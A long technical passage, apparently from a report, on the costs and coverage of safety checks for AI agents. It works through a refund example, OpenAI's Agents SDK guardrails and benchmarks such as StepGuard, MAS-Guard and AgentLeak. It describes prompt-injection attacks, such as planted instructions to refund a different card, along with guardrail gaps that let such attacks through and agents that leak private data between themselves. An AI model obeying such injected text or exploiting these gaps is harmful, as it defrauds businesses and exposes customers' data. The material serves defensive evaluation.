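Two checks can also differ greatly in how much input they need. A rule on refund size checks one tool call, while a model that judges whether the refund fits the conversation may need to read everything that came before.

Suppose each step adds 500 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) to the history, and one check per step rereads the whole history. The first check reads 500 tokens, the second 1,000 and the third 1,500. After *n* steps, the checks have read a total of 500 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens, which is 27,500 for 10 steps and 2,525,000 for 100. Ten times as many steps and checks therefore require about 92 times as much reading.

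This calculation leaves out the instructions that the checking model reads each time and assumes that every step is the same length. More importantly, it assumes that nothing is saved from one check to the next. *AgentTrust* describes a method that uses fewer tokens, in which the checking model reads only the new text and a short summary of its previous verdict. In the example, if the summary takes 100 tokens, checking 100 steps uses 60,000 tokens instead of 2,525,000, and the total again grows linearly with the number of steps.

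*AgentTrust* tested this method on simulated sessions of 50 turns, each starting with about 6,250 tokens of text. The method used about 96,000 tokens per session, compared with about 750,000 for rereading everything at every turn. The saving depends on new text being added at the end, because a change to earlier text often forced a full reread. *AgentTrust* estimated the token counts without running a model, so the test can't show whether the shorter input leads to worse verdicts.

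Shortening the history also reduces token use. If each check reads only the last ten steps, 100 steps use 477,500 tokens. Lin and colleagues go further and cut the task context in their safety judge's prompt to 500 characters.

The checker may lose text it needs. Kang and colleagues removed the conversation from their checker's input, leaving only the policy, the proposed call and the results of earlier calls. The agent then failed in all 104 runs of the tasks that required a change, whereas it succeeded 26 percent of the time when the checker could read the conversation. Without the customer's words, the checker couldn't distinguish a change the customer had agreed to from one that broke the policy.

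### What the checks cost in time and money

Published times for a single check range from under two milliseconds to several seconds, depending mostly on the kind of checker. In *AgentTrust*, the rules took a median of 1.72 milliseconds per action, while a general-purpose language model took about 1.3 seconds to judge the same actions. In *AgentRedBench* (2026), a small classifier that examines tool results took 39 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

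Larger checkers take longer. In *StepGuard* (2026), Zheng, Li and colleagues trained a fairly small language model to judge tool calls, and it took 0.6 seconds per call. The checker in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) took 1.57 seconds per step and gave a reason for each verdict. Kang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as both agent and checker, and the median delay for an approved call was 7.9 seconds, including the tool's run time.

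The table below multiplies these times by the number of check runs in the refund example.

| Checker | Time per check | One refund, lean (6) | One refund, thorough (14) | 50 refunds, lean (202) | 50 refunds, thorough (602) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, from *AgentTrust* | 1.72 ms | 0.01 s | 0.02 s | 0.3 s | 1 s |
| Small classifier, from *AgentRedBench* | 39 ms | 0.2 s | 0.5 s | 8 s | 23 s |
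| Model trained to judge tool calls, from Zheng, Li and colleagues | 0.6 s | 4 s | 8 s | 2 min | 6 min |
| Model that gives reasons, from *SAFETY SENTRY* | 1.57 s | 9 s | 22 s | 5 min | 16 min |
| GPT-5.4, from Kang and colleagues | 7.9 s | 47 s | 1 min 51 s | 27 min | 79 min |

These estimates are rough because the original measurements used different hardware and tasks, and the multiplication assumes that checks run one after another and take equally long at every point in the workflow. Still, the choice of checker affects the total time far more than whether the scheme is thorough or lean. Checking everything with rules takes about a second for 50 refunds, while the slowest model takes 27 minutes even in the lean scheme.

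Measurements on whole tasks show a similar pattern. Zheng, Li and colleagues checked every tool call, an average of 4.22 per task, and the checks took up about 7 percent of the task time. Kang and colleagues ran only 1.27 checks per task, but the average task time rose from 32.4 to 45.3 seconds, partly because blocked calls led to extra conversation. With a smaller model as the checker, the average was 32.8 seconds, almost the same as without checks. The full-size checker raised the cost of a task from about 5.4 to 6.5 cents.

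Several designs save time by using a language model only when faster checks can't decide. Lin and colleagues first give each call a risk score based on fixed rules. Calls with low scores go through, calls with high scores are blocked, and only those in between go to a judge model. In *ToolFence* (2026), calls that match a plan and its permitted arguments skip the model check. The average task took 10.3 seconds with ToolFence, compared with 6.3 without any defence. CaMeL, a defence that calls a model repeatedly to write restricted code, took 81.7 seconds on the same tasks.

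*AgentBouncer* (2026) examines system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system. This is a finer level than tool calls, since a single tool call can produce many system calls. The system referred an average of 7.8 decisions per coding task to a language model, which added 38 percent to the cost and 79 percent to the time. A competing system, AgentSentinel, made 63.7 model calls per task and added 364 percent to the cost and 356 percent to the time. The two systems differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the number of model calls predicts the added cost and time better than the number of places checked.

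One run of a check may include several model calls. The checker in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) works in three stages and makes 3.6 model calls per case on average, which took 7.5 seconds with one model and 2.9 seconds with a faster one. A developer who plans for one model call per check would underestimate the time and money such a design requires.

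### Adding a person's approval

A person's approval also counts as a check run. Suppose the shop keeps the lean scheme's six automated checks and the employee also approves some tool calls. At an assumed 20 seconds per approval, the totals are as follows.

| What the employee approves | Approvals for one refund | All check runs for one refund | Approvals for 50 refunds | All check runs for 50 refunds | Employee's time for 50 refunds |
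|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every tool call | 6 | 12 | 300 | 502 | 100 min |
| Only the refund | 1 | 7 | 50 | 252 | 17 min |
| Nothing | 0 | 6 | 0 | 202 | None |

Approving every call takes six times as long as approving only the refunds, and half of the approvals are for look-ups that change nothing. With fewer approvals, the agent still reads the same untrusted messages and has the same three side effects, so the workflow still needs six automated checks.

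A faster automated check can take up more of the employee's time. *SAFETY SENTRY* compares its checker with a version of *Llama Guard* that takes 0.15 seconds per step but returns only a verdict of safe or unsafe. If that verdict sends a call to a person, they have to go through the whole record to find the problem. The slower checker gives a reason and, when it needs a decision from the user, a question to answer. In the refund example, the slower checker would save time overall if its explanation saved the employee more than the extra 1.4 seconds on average.

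The shop could also have the agent prepare all 50 refunds and present them as one list before paying any. That would reduce 50 approvals to one, but the employee would still have to read 50 amounts and 50 card numbers.

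## Where guardrails run in OpenAI's Agents SDK

The count of 14 check runs for one refund applies only if a developer can put a check on every call and result, but the toolkit used to build the agent limits where checks can go. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building one agent or several that share a job, offers three kinds of guardrail.

According to OpenAI, an input guardrail checks the user's request, but only for the first agent in a chain. An output guardrail runs only for the agent that produces the final output. A tool guardrail belongs to one tool and runs whenever any agent calls it.

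Developers attach input and output guardrails to individual agents because, as OpenAI's *Guardrails* explains, different agents often need different ones. However, an agent's guardrails don't always run when the agent does. For example, an input guardrail on the second agent in a chain never runs.

A tool guardrail can check a call before the tool runs, the result afterwards, or both. It can allow the call, reject it with a message to the agent, or raise an error that stops the whole run. After a rejection, the agent can try again. For example, if it proposes a $400 refund for a $40 kettle, the message can include the refund limit so that the agent can correct the amount.

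### A refund handled by three agents

Suppose the shop splits the six-step refund among three agents. A manager agent receives the employee's request and calls a records agent, which reads the customer's messages, the order and the policy. The manager agent next calls a payments agent, which issues the refund, updates the order and emails the customer. The manager agent then reports to the employee.

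The manager calls each specialist as a tool, so the workflow has eight tool calls instead of six. The thorough scheme would need 2 × 8 + 2 = 18 check runs.

In the middle column below, the shop has one input guardrail and one output guardrail, both on the manager. In the last column, it also has guardrails on the calls and results of the six ordinary tools.

| Event | Input and output guardrails only | Tool guardrails added |
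|---|---|---|
| Employee's request to the manager | Checked | Checked |
| Manager's instructions to the records agent | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| Read the customer's messages: call and result | Both unchecked | Both checked |
| Look up the order: call and result | Both unchecked | Both checked |
| Look up the refund policy: call and result | Both unchecked | Both checked |
| Records agent's answer to the manager | Unchecked | Unchecked |
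| Manager's instructions to the payments agent | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| Issue the refund: call and result | Both unchecked | Both checked |
| Update the order record: call and result | Both unchecked | Both checked |
| Email the customer: call and result | Both unchecked | Both checked |
| Payments agent's answer to the manager | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| Manager's report to the employee | Checked | Checked |

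The input and output guardrails cover 2 of the 18 points, and the tool guardrails bring the total to 14. The remaining four, the messages between agents, stay unchecked because the function that turns an agent into a tool has no setting for tool guardrails (OpenAI's *安全防护措施*, the Chinese edition of the Python guide).

Those messages can carry harm from one agent to another. If a customer's message contains an instruction to pay a different card and the guardrail on that result misses it, the records agent might report the new card number to the payments agent as a fact about the order. The wording of that report would not look suspicious, because it would no longer contain an instruction.

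A rule on the refund tool could still stop the payment by comparing the card with the one used for the order. The rule would work no matter which agent proposed the refund or how the wrong card number got into the request. For workflows with a manager, OpenAI advises, "Put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect."

The shop could also avoid the unchecked messages by using one agent with all six tools. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends starting with a single agent, because splitting the work too early creates more prompts and more places that need approval without necessarily improving the workflow.

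### When one agent hands over to another

An agent can hand the conversation over to a specialist, which then replies to the user directly, instead of calling the specialist and waiting for its answer. OpenAI's *Handoffs* describes how the model requests this through what looks like an ordinary tool, with a name such as "transfer_to_refund_agent". But the SDK processes the request separately from normal tool calls, so tool guardrails do not apply to the handoff.

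Handoffs also change which output guardrail runs. If the manager hands the refund to the records agent, which hands it to the payments agent, the payments agent writes the final reply, so the manager's output guardrail never runs. The shop would need an output guardrail on every agent that might finish the job.

By default, the new agent receives the entire conversation, so an instruction hidden in a customer's message can reach the payments agent verbatim. A developer can write a filter that removes parts of the history first. The SDK can also validate the format of details passed with the handoff, such as a reason and a priority, but this doesn't check whether the reason is true.

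### Tools that tool guardrails do not cover

Tool guardrails apply to function tools, which run code supplied by the developer. They do not cover the SDK's hosted tools, such as web search, file search and the code interpreter, or its built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and editing files.

Guardrails don't cover hosted tools connected through MCP, a common standard for linking models to outside software. Arcjet, a company that compares its own security product with the SDK, reports that guardrails can cover tools from local MCP servers if the developer configures them.

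Because of these gaps, a payments agent that could run shell commands might contact the payment provider directly, without triggering the guardrail on the refund tool. The simplest fix is to withhold shell access. If the agent needs it, a person can approve each command, since the SDK's approval system covers shell commands and sensitive MCP actions as well as function tools. For web search, the shop could write its own function tool to fetch the pages and put a guardrail on the result.

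The ready-made checks in a companion library from OpenAI also run only at certain points. The library checks for prompt injection before and after each tool call, but for personal data only in an agent's input and output. In the refund workflow, the personal-data check would examine the manager's report but miss another customer's address in the email, so the shop would have to add its own guardrail to the email tool.

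### Input checks that finish too late

Even an input guardrail on the right agent may finish only after the agent has acted. In parallel mode, the default, the SDK starts the guardrail and the agent at the same time. If the guardrail then finds a problem, the SDK stops the run, but the agent may already have used tools. In blocking mode, the agent starts only after the guardrail has finished.

Suppose a customer can ask an agent to cancel an order, and the input guardrail takes 1.5 seconds. The model requests the cancellation after 1 second, and the tool takes another 0.2 seconds. In parallel mode, the agent cancels the order 0.3 seconds before the guardrail finishes, and stopping the run does not restore the order. Blocking mode would prevent the cancellation but add 1.5 seconds to every harmless request.

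The six-step refund is less exposed because three look-ups come first, so the guardrail would probably finish before the payment, although parallel mode does not guarantee it. OpenAI recommends blocking mode when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and parallel mode when speed matters more than avoiding wasted work.

Output guardrails have no parallel mode because they need the agent's finished output. A guardrail on a tool call always runs before the tool, so the cancellation tool could have its own check even if the input guardrail runs in parallel.

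### How a run waits for approval

If the shop marks the refund tool as needing a person's approval, the run pauses at the refund request, and the application keeps its saved state until the employee decides. The application should then resume that run, so that the decision applies to the request the employee saw. If it started a new turn instead, the model would decide again what to do, and might repeat the look-ups or propose a different amount.

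Unlike the manager's guardrails, approval can apply to tools anywhere in the workflow. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the whole run pauses even when the tool belongs to a specialist, and the application handles the approval request through the outer run. The shop can require approval before the manager calls the payments agent, before the payments agent issues the refund, or both. Requiring it before the refund is more useful, because the amount and card may not be settled when the manager calls the payments agent.

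The Japanese edition of OpenAI's *Human in the loop* describes an option that weakens this protection by approving every use of the same tool for the rest of the run. In a run with 50 refunds, an employee who chose this option at the first refund would also approve the other 49, whatever their amounts.

If the employee doesn't approve the refund until the next morning, a colleague may already have paid the customer. Code inside the refund tool should therefore check for an earlier payment just before it sends the money. It's also possible that nobody will respond to the approval request. For agents that carry out security tests, OpenAI advises refusing the action if the review times out.

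### What checks between agents add

How much would it help to check the four unchecked messages in the refund workflow? In *MAS-Guard*, Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) tested an Oracle system that checks both the work inside each agent and the messages between agents.

Inside each agent, the system uses three AI classifiers to look for malicious instructions in the user's message, malicious instructions in tool results, and tool calls the user did not want. These checks resemble the SDK's input and tool guardrails.

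The system checks messages between agents against each agent's "charter", a written contract that sets out its role, what it may send and receive, and what it may do. Fixed rules check things like the message's format and whether one agent may contact another, and a classifier judges whether the content fits the charter. The charter checks also cover some messages to and from users and tools, so their results don't measure messages between agents alone.

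The tests used 6,615 attacks and 1,850 harmless tasks from six benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks involve several agents, and two involve one. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded when GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, ran the agents. OmniLeak is the team's reconstruction of an earlier benchmark, and its score measures how much data leaked.

| Benchmark | No checks | Checks inside agents only | Charter checks only | Both |
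|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACIArena (several agents) | 24.0 | 23.8 | 11.1 | 11.0 |
| AgentLeak (several agents) | 23.1 | 10.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| TAMAS (several agents) | 7.6 | 5.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| OmniLeak (several agents) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Agent Security Bench (one agent) | 44.6 | 15.0 | 38.9 | 13.2 |
| OverThink (one agent) | 34.5 | 0.0 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| All attacks | 27.1 | 7.8 | 22.0 | 4.8 |

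The charter checks' effect looks small in the overall figures because more than half of the attacks targeted a single agent. Across the four multi-agent benchmarks, weighted by number of attacks, about 14 percent of attacks succeeded without checks, about 11 percent with checks inside agents, and about 5 percent with charter checks, whether alone or combined with the checks inside agents. ACIArena and AgentLeak account for most of the improvement, while the smaller difference on TAMAS is within the margin of error.

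In one AgentLeak case, an assistant tried to send a colleague an ordinary draft letter that included a made-up social security number and a request to remember it. The checks inside the agent allowed the message, but the charter check blocked it because the colleague was not supposed to receive the number. The agents still completed the task.

Most of the benefit came from the classifier that reads the messages. The fixed rules alone reduced overall attack success only from 27.1 to 26.4 percent, because many attacks used permitted routes and valid formats. Fixed rules can still enforce a clear ban, such as one on web addresses in messages.

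With all checks on, the success rate on harmless tasks fell from 50.0 to 48.4 percent, which met the team's target of staying within the margin of error of the unguarded result. The checks raised some false alarms, including one that blocked a request containing only authorised data. With two other agent models, the overall attack success rate fell from 30.6 to 4.2 percent and from 30.9 to 8.8 percent.

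A real shop might not do as well. Kachuee and colleagues had an AI model write most of the charters from each benchmark's documentation and sample cases. The AgentLeak charters listed exactly which data each case allowed and prohibited. A shop would have to work out those permissions itself, and any omission from the charter could let an attack through.

The tests also favoured the system in how they handled approvals. They did not simulate a person's response, so no action that needed confirmation went ahead, whereas a careless employee might have approved some. The system also lets a message through if its checks take too long, which is the opposite of what OpenAI advises for security-testing agents.

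Charter checks are especially useful when an agent belongs to another company and the shop cannot put guardrails inside it, because they can examine the request sent to the agent and the answer it returns. But if an outside payments agent has already refunded the wrong card, checking its answer cannot prevent the refund.

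## Two tests of what a final-output check misses

Checking an agent's answer cannot undo a refund, but it might reveal an earlier problem in the run, though only if that problem is visible in the answer. Researchers at NVIDIA and the security company Lakera AI measured how much of an attack remains visible at the end of a workflow. A second team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and several universities trained StepGuard, a small model that judges each tool call before it runs.

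### Measuring attacks at three points

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) tests NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, which writes reports from a user's documents and the web. AI-Q turns the user's request into several search queries, retrieves passages and summarises them. It then reviews the summary, searches for more material and formats the result as a report. The stages always run in the same order and each loop repeats a set number of times, so AI-Q has much less freedom than the refund agent.

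In 8 of the 22 scenarios, the attack was the user's own request, such as one for dangerous information. In the other 14, the user asked for something harmless and the attack was in the search results. Some of these attacks were meant to add an unrelated link or false figures to the report. The team put the attack text directly into the retrieved passages, so the results don't account for the chance that a search would miss a planted document.

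The team then scored each attack from 0 (no effect) to 1 (full success) at three points: the first summary, the reviewed summary and the final report. Each of the 22 scenarios had 21 versions of the attack, and each version ran five times, giving 2,310 runs and 6,930 scores. The published data set contains 10,796 traces, each recording one complete run, from this experiment and related ones with and without defences.

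A language model assigned most of the scores. On a sample of 99 final reports, it gave the same score as a human in 76.8 percent of cases and came within half a point in 98 percent. Its average score was 0.27, compared with 0.30 for the human, so the scores may slightly understate the attacks.

### Attacks that fade before the report

| Where the attack entered | Average score in the first summary | Average score in the final report |
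|---|---|---|
| User's request | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Search results | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Attacks in search results lost more than half of their effect on the way to the report. (The paper also says that the two later stages reduced the risk by 68 and 65 percent. Those figures look like the shares that remained after each stage, since 0.38 × 0.68 × 0.65 is about 0.17.)

A check on the report would therefore have had less to find than a check on the first summary. The paper gives only averages, but they imply a minimum number of affected runs. One run's score can fall by at most 1, so an average fall of 0.21 means the score fell in at least 21 percent of the runs, or about 309 of 1,470. Some of those reports may still have contained part of the attack, so the number of clean reports from affected runs is unknown.

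The fading helped AI-Q's users. AI-Q's tools can only search and read, so a planted sentence in the first summary could do little harm unless it reached the report. In the refund workflow, a planted message could fade from the report in the same way, but any payment it had caused to the wrong card would still have gone through.

Attacks in the user's request did not weaken from stage to stage. Requests for dangerous information scored about 0.6 at all three points, probably because the later stages were refining exactly what the user had asked for. A check on the final report therefore has as much evidence of these attacks as a check at an earlier stage.

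These results come from one fixed workflow, and Ghosh and colleagues call them early and directional. An agent that chooses its own steps might weaken an attack less than this workflow did, or might strengthen it.

### Clean answers from runs that leaked data

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) compared final outputs with what happened inside the run. Its benchmark has 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario gives the agents 29 private facts, but the task requires only three, and sharing any of the others counts as a leak. In one healthcare workflow, an agent returned a harmless appointment confirmation after sending another agent the patient's complete medical record.

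When several agents worked together, the final output leaked in 27.2 percent of runs. The share of runs with a leak rose to 68.9 percent when messages between agents and shared memory were also counted. So 41.7 percent of runs had a clean final output but leaked internally, which is about 57 percent of all runs with clean final outputs.

This definition of a leak is strict. If the shop's records agent sends a customer's whole file to the payments agent, that counts as a leak even if no outsider ever sees it. Such sharing increases the damage a later attack could do, but it isn't the same as sending the file to a stranger. The tests also used older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

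### Training a model to judge the next call

Zheng, Li and colleagues built StepGuard, a 4-billion-parameter model that reads the user's request, the list of tools, the history so far and the proposed tool call, then labels the call safe or unsafe. It can also review a finished trajectory.

StepGuard reports separately whether the history contains a source of risk. If a customer's message contains a planted instruction to pay a new card, but the refund agent ignores it and proposes to pay the original card, the payment is safe even though the history contains an attack. A check that reacted only to the message would block a refund that the shop owes.

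Real examples of agents causing harm are rare, so the team generated artificial ones. A language model first produced a trajectory containing an unsafe action. The team kept everything before the first such action and had the model generate two safe continuations, one in which the agent refuses to go on and another in which it recognises the danger and finds a safe way to finish the task.

For a refund, the shared history might contain the order and a planted instruction to pay a new card. In the unsafe version, the agent pays the new card. In one safe version it declines to pay, and in the other it pays the card the customer used for the order. Because the history is the same in all three, StepGuard has to learn the difference between safe and unsafe from what the agent does next.

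The team also generated attack-free trajectories that used the same tools. Without them, a model might learn to treat any use of a payment tool as a warning sign.

After the first round of training, StepGuard correctly classified 91.1 percent of unsafe examples but only 69.3 percent of safe ones. A second round gave more weight to whichever kind it classified less accurately. The final model correctly classified 86.4 percent of unsafe examples and 78.4 percent of safe ones, so it missed more unsafe examples but raised fewer false alarms. In live tests, agents completed 5 to 7 percentage points more of their users' tasks with this model than with one trained without the extra weighting in the second round, while attack success rose by only 0.3 points.

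### What F1 measures

Zheng, Li and colleagues report two scores for each checker. Accuracy is the share of all its verdicts that are correct. F1 measures how well it identifies unsafe cases, and combines two other numbers:

- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are actually unsafe. False alarms lower it.
- Recall is the share of unsafe cases that the checker flags. Misses lower it.

The formula is F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), usually multiplied by 100. Suppose a checker examines 100 proposed calls, of which 30 are unsafe. It flags 40 calls, including 24 of the unsafe ones. Its precision is 24/40, or 60 percent, and its recall is 24/30, or 80 percent, which gives an F1 of about 69. A checker needs both high precision and high recall to score well.

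Accuracy alone can make a useless checker look reasonable. One *ToolSafe* test set contains 1,220 proposed calls from runs with prompt-injection attacks, of which 868 are safe. A checker that approved every call would have an accuracy of 71.1 percent and an F1 of 0. Qwen3-Guard, a model that filters harmful content, got the same scores in the StepGuard comparison.

### Content filters and injected actions

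The table gives F1 scores from the StepGuard comparison. The "finished trajectories" column shows the average across three benchmarks. The other two columns cover proposed calls, first in runs with prompt injection and then in runs where the user openly asks for something harmful.

| Checker | Finished trajectories | Proposed calls, prompt injection | Proposed calls, openly harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
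| Qwen3-Guard (content filter) | 19.1 | 0.0 | 77.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 (content filter) | 15.7 | 26.1 | 82.3 |
| AgentDoG (agent guard) | 77.8 | 55.6 | 66.6 |
| TS-Guard (agent guard) | 58.4 | 83.5 | 76.4 |
| StepGuard (agent guard) | 83.3 | 93.0 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.4 (general model) | 84.4 | 90.3 | 76.4 |

The content filters did well when the user openly asked for harm, and Llama Guard 3 beat StepGuard on those cases by about 7 points. The filters did badly on prompt injection, where the harmful call often looks ordinary. For example, a payment to a thief's card contains no violent or hateful language.

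*ToolSafe* found the same pattern in its own tests. On the prompt-injection calls, Qwen3-Guard caught 1.7 percent of the unsafe ones and Llama Guard 3 caught 21.9 percent. On openly harmful requests, both caught more than 80 percent. TS-Guard, the checker that *ToolSafe* introduced, caught 89.5 percent of the unsafe prompt-injection calls.

The content filters missed most of the harm in these tests, even though they had the whole record of each finished trajectory, including every call and result. A final check that reads the full record therefore has to judge what the agent did as well as filter content.

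StepGuard's weaker score on openly harmful requests may come from its training data, which contained few of them. In an experiment, adding 1,000 such examples raised F1 by 7.8 points on those requests and lowered it by only 0.2 points on prompt injection.

GPT-5.4, a large general model, scored about as well as StepGuard overall, so StepGuard's main advantage is that it is smaller and costs less to run on every call.

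### Judging a finished run and judging the next call

*AgentDoG* (2026) presents a model that reviews an agent's complete trajectory and traces a risky action back to the steps or sentences that triggered it. TS-Guard, also built for agents, evaluates a single proposed call using the history up to that point. It checks whether the user's request is harmful, whether the call is linked to an attack, and whether the call is safe.

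| Checker | Accuracy on finished trajectories (%) | Accuracy on proposed calls (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG | 74.1 | 52.5 |
| TS-Guard | 71.5 | 84.0 |
| StepGuard | 83.0 | 84.8 |

AgentDoG was slightly better than TS-Guard at reviewing finished runs and far worse at judging the next call. The two columns use different benchmarks, but TS-Guard's score rose from the first to the second while AgentDoG's fell. This suggests that the tasks call for different skills, not just that the second benchmark was harder.

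Most of AgentDoG's errors on proposed calls were false alarms. It correctly judged 98.8 percent of unsafe calls but only 26.5 percent of safe ones. This may be because a finished trajectory shows what the agent eventually did about a suspicious message, while a checker that runs before the call has only the message and the proposal. A model that treats the message as proof of harm will block almost everything, including most legitimate refunds in a shop.

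This comparison used the original AgentDoG and did not include *AgentDoG 1.5*.

The team also tested the guards on 100 traces from the AI-Q data set, which people had labelled by hand. The assistant had done something unsafe in 50 traces and had met an attack but behaved safely in another 25. The remaining 25 contained no attack. StepGuard judged 82 traces correctly, compared with 57 for AgentDoG and 56 for TS-Guard. It missed 6 of the 50 unsafe traces and raised false alarms on 12 of the 50 safe ones. The result is useful because the traces came from a different team's system. However, the sample is small, and StepGuard was reviewing finished runs rather than blocking calls.

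### Live tests

A guard's good score on recorded calls doesn't guarantee that an agent will still finish its work when the guard can block its calls. The StepGuard team therefore tested one agent with different guards that checked every call before it ran. When a guard blocked a call, the agent got a message to reconsider and could try something else.

The tests used three benchmarks. AgentDojo plants instructions in the data an agent reads during tasks such as banking and email. AgentDyn does the same in longer, more open-ended tasks, where some outside instructions are helpful and the agent should follow them. AgentHarm contains openly malicious requests, and its "malicious score" measures how far the agent carries them out.

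| Measure (%) | No guard | TS-Guard | StepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, attacks that succeeded | 25.1 | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| AgentDojo, users' tasks completed | 89.7 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| AgentDyn, attacks that succeeded | 21.2 | 13.8 | 9.3 |
| AgentDyn, users' tasks completed | 73.3 | 70.0 | 66.7 |
| AgentHarm, malicious score | 22.8 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| AgentHarm, harmless tasks completed | 70.9 | 58.4 | 52.8 |

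Zheng, Li and colleagues report that, across the first two benchmarks, StepGuard reduced average attack success by 77.3 percent in relative terms, from about 23 to 5 percent. Task completion fell by 2.8 percentage points, from 81.5 to 78.7 percent.

The averages combine very different results from the benchmarks. On AgentDojo, StepGuard stopped about 95 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, with no drop in task completion. On AgentDyn, it stopped about 56 percent, and task completion fell by 6.6 points. A real shop's work may be closer to AgentDyn, because customers and couriers often send instructions that an agent should follow, such as a change of delivery address.

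The summary also leaves out AgentHarm, where StepGuard sharply cut the malicious score but completion of harmless tasks fell by 18 points. TS-Guard let more attacks through on all three benchmarks, but agents completed more tasks with it. The choice between them therefore depends on how much a missed attack and a false alarm would each harm the shop.

How a system responds to a flagged call can matter as much as the decision to flag it. In *ToolSafe*'s own tests on AgentDojo, a GPT-4o agent under attack completed 26.9 percent of users' tasks without a guard. Ending the run when TS-Guard detected a problem reduced that to 20.8 percent. When TS-Guard instead explained the problem to the agent and let it continue, completion rose to 42.8 percent. Both approaches cut the attack success rate from 56.2 percent to about 1 percent. Ending the run also abandons the user's legitimate task, which the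 agent can return to if it gets feedback instead.

### How far the StepGuard results apply

StepGuard's training data is synthetic. One language model generated the trajectories, simulated most of the tool results, labelled the actions and judged the quality of the examples, so StepGuard may have inherited that model's mistakes. The benchmarks don't fully cover very long workflows, teams of agents, or attackers who adapt to the guard. An attacker who could test messages against StepGuard might find some that it misses.

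The team also evaluated its own model, and its paper shares authors with both *ToolSafe* and *AgentDoG*. The hand-labelled AI-Q traces reduce this concern somewhat, but the live results would be more convincing if an unrelated group repeated them.

The team's review of 575 errors shows where a shop might have trouble. Of the 307 false alarms, 44 percent were harmless uses of sensitive tools, a category that would include an ordinary refund. In another 26 percent, the run contained something suspicious but the agent behaved safely. The 268 misses were more varied, and about one in six involved harm that developed over several steps.

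### Where a final-output check still helps

A guard on tool calls doesn't examine the agent's reply to the user, because the reply is not a tool call. If the refund agent looks up the wrong order and tells a customer someone else's address, the guard may permit each look-up, and the leak happens only in the reply. In 43.2 percent of AgentLeak's single-agent runs, the final output contained private data that the agent should not have shared.

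Finding these leaks takes more than searching for fixed patterns. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested leak detection methods on 1,000 pieces of text. Searching for planted markers and known formats, such as card numbers, found only 18 percent of the leaks, because most were paraphrased. Adding a language model raised this to 93 percent, with false alarms on about 5 percent of the harmless text.

A final check also suits workflows whose main product is text. In a second experiment, Ghosh and colleagues sent AI-Q 2,200 harmful requests. They put a small content filter at the final stage and added safety rules to the prompts of the earlier stages. Attack success fell from 24.0 to 3.7 percent. Because this figure combines the effects of both changes, it's unclear how much of the drop came from the filter, but the result fits the earlier finding that harmful requests remain visible in the report.

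Ghosh and colleagues argue against putting a defence at every point in a workflow, because extra checks slow it down and can interfere with harmless work. They recommend testing the system first and protecting the places where attacks have the most effect. For a research assistant that can only search and read, the final report is one of those places. For the refund agent, protecting the payment call is more urgent.

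Reviewing the whole trajectory at the end can still limit the damage after a bad payment. A model such as AgentDoG could identify the customer message that led the agent to refund the wrong card. The shop could then contact its payment provider and search other refunds for the same message.

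## Claude Code and the approval of every action

A review of the finished run comes too late to stop a payment. The most direct way to stop one in time is to ask a person before every action, and Claude Code came close to that at launch. It could read files freely but needed the user's approval to write a file, use the network or run a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer, such as one that deletes a folder). Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says this was workable only because the average user was a developer who could read the commands. Within weeks, though, Anthropic saw signs of approval fatigue, with people paying less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them.

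### Approval fatigue

Anthropic first tried to reduce the number of prompts. A sandbox, which limits what the agent's commands can reach, cut them by 84 percent in Anthropic's internal use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that people still approved 93 percent of prompts, and by August the share was 97 percent.

The 39 percent rejection rate for plans also comes from the August data. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that users scrutinise plans more closely than single commands. That is plausible, but a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, while a command such as "run the tests" leaves little to disagree with. The two rates therefore aren't directly comparable as measures of attention.

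Many users had also set Claude Code to prompt them less often. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Most of these rules were very broad. 5 percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts switched off. Without an automatic check, Claude Code's actions would often have run unchecked for these users.

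Other studies have found similar habits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites earlier work in which people paid less attention to browser warnings after seeing them repeatedly. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (batches of code changes submitted for approval) written by AI agents. Over 11,429 reviews, approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points as reviewers gained experience, and the effort they put into comments on the code fell by 22 percent. The agents' pull requests had not become smaller, and approval of human-written ones in the same projects fell over the same period. Reviewers may have partly learned which agents to trust, but even so, they were looking less closely at the work.

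Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to stop developers from approving agents' actions without close review. In a survey of 201 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 73 percent knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm did so more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action in the survey.

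Some prompts are also hard to judge, even for someone paying attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

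### What 1,053 testers approved

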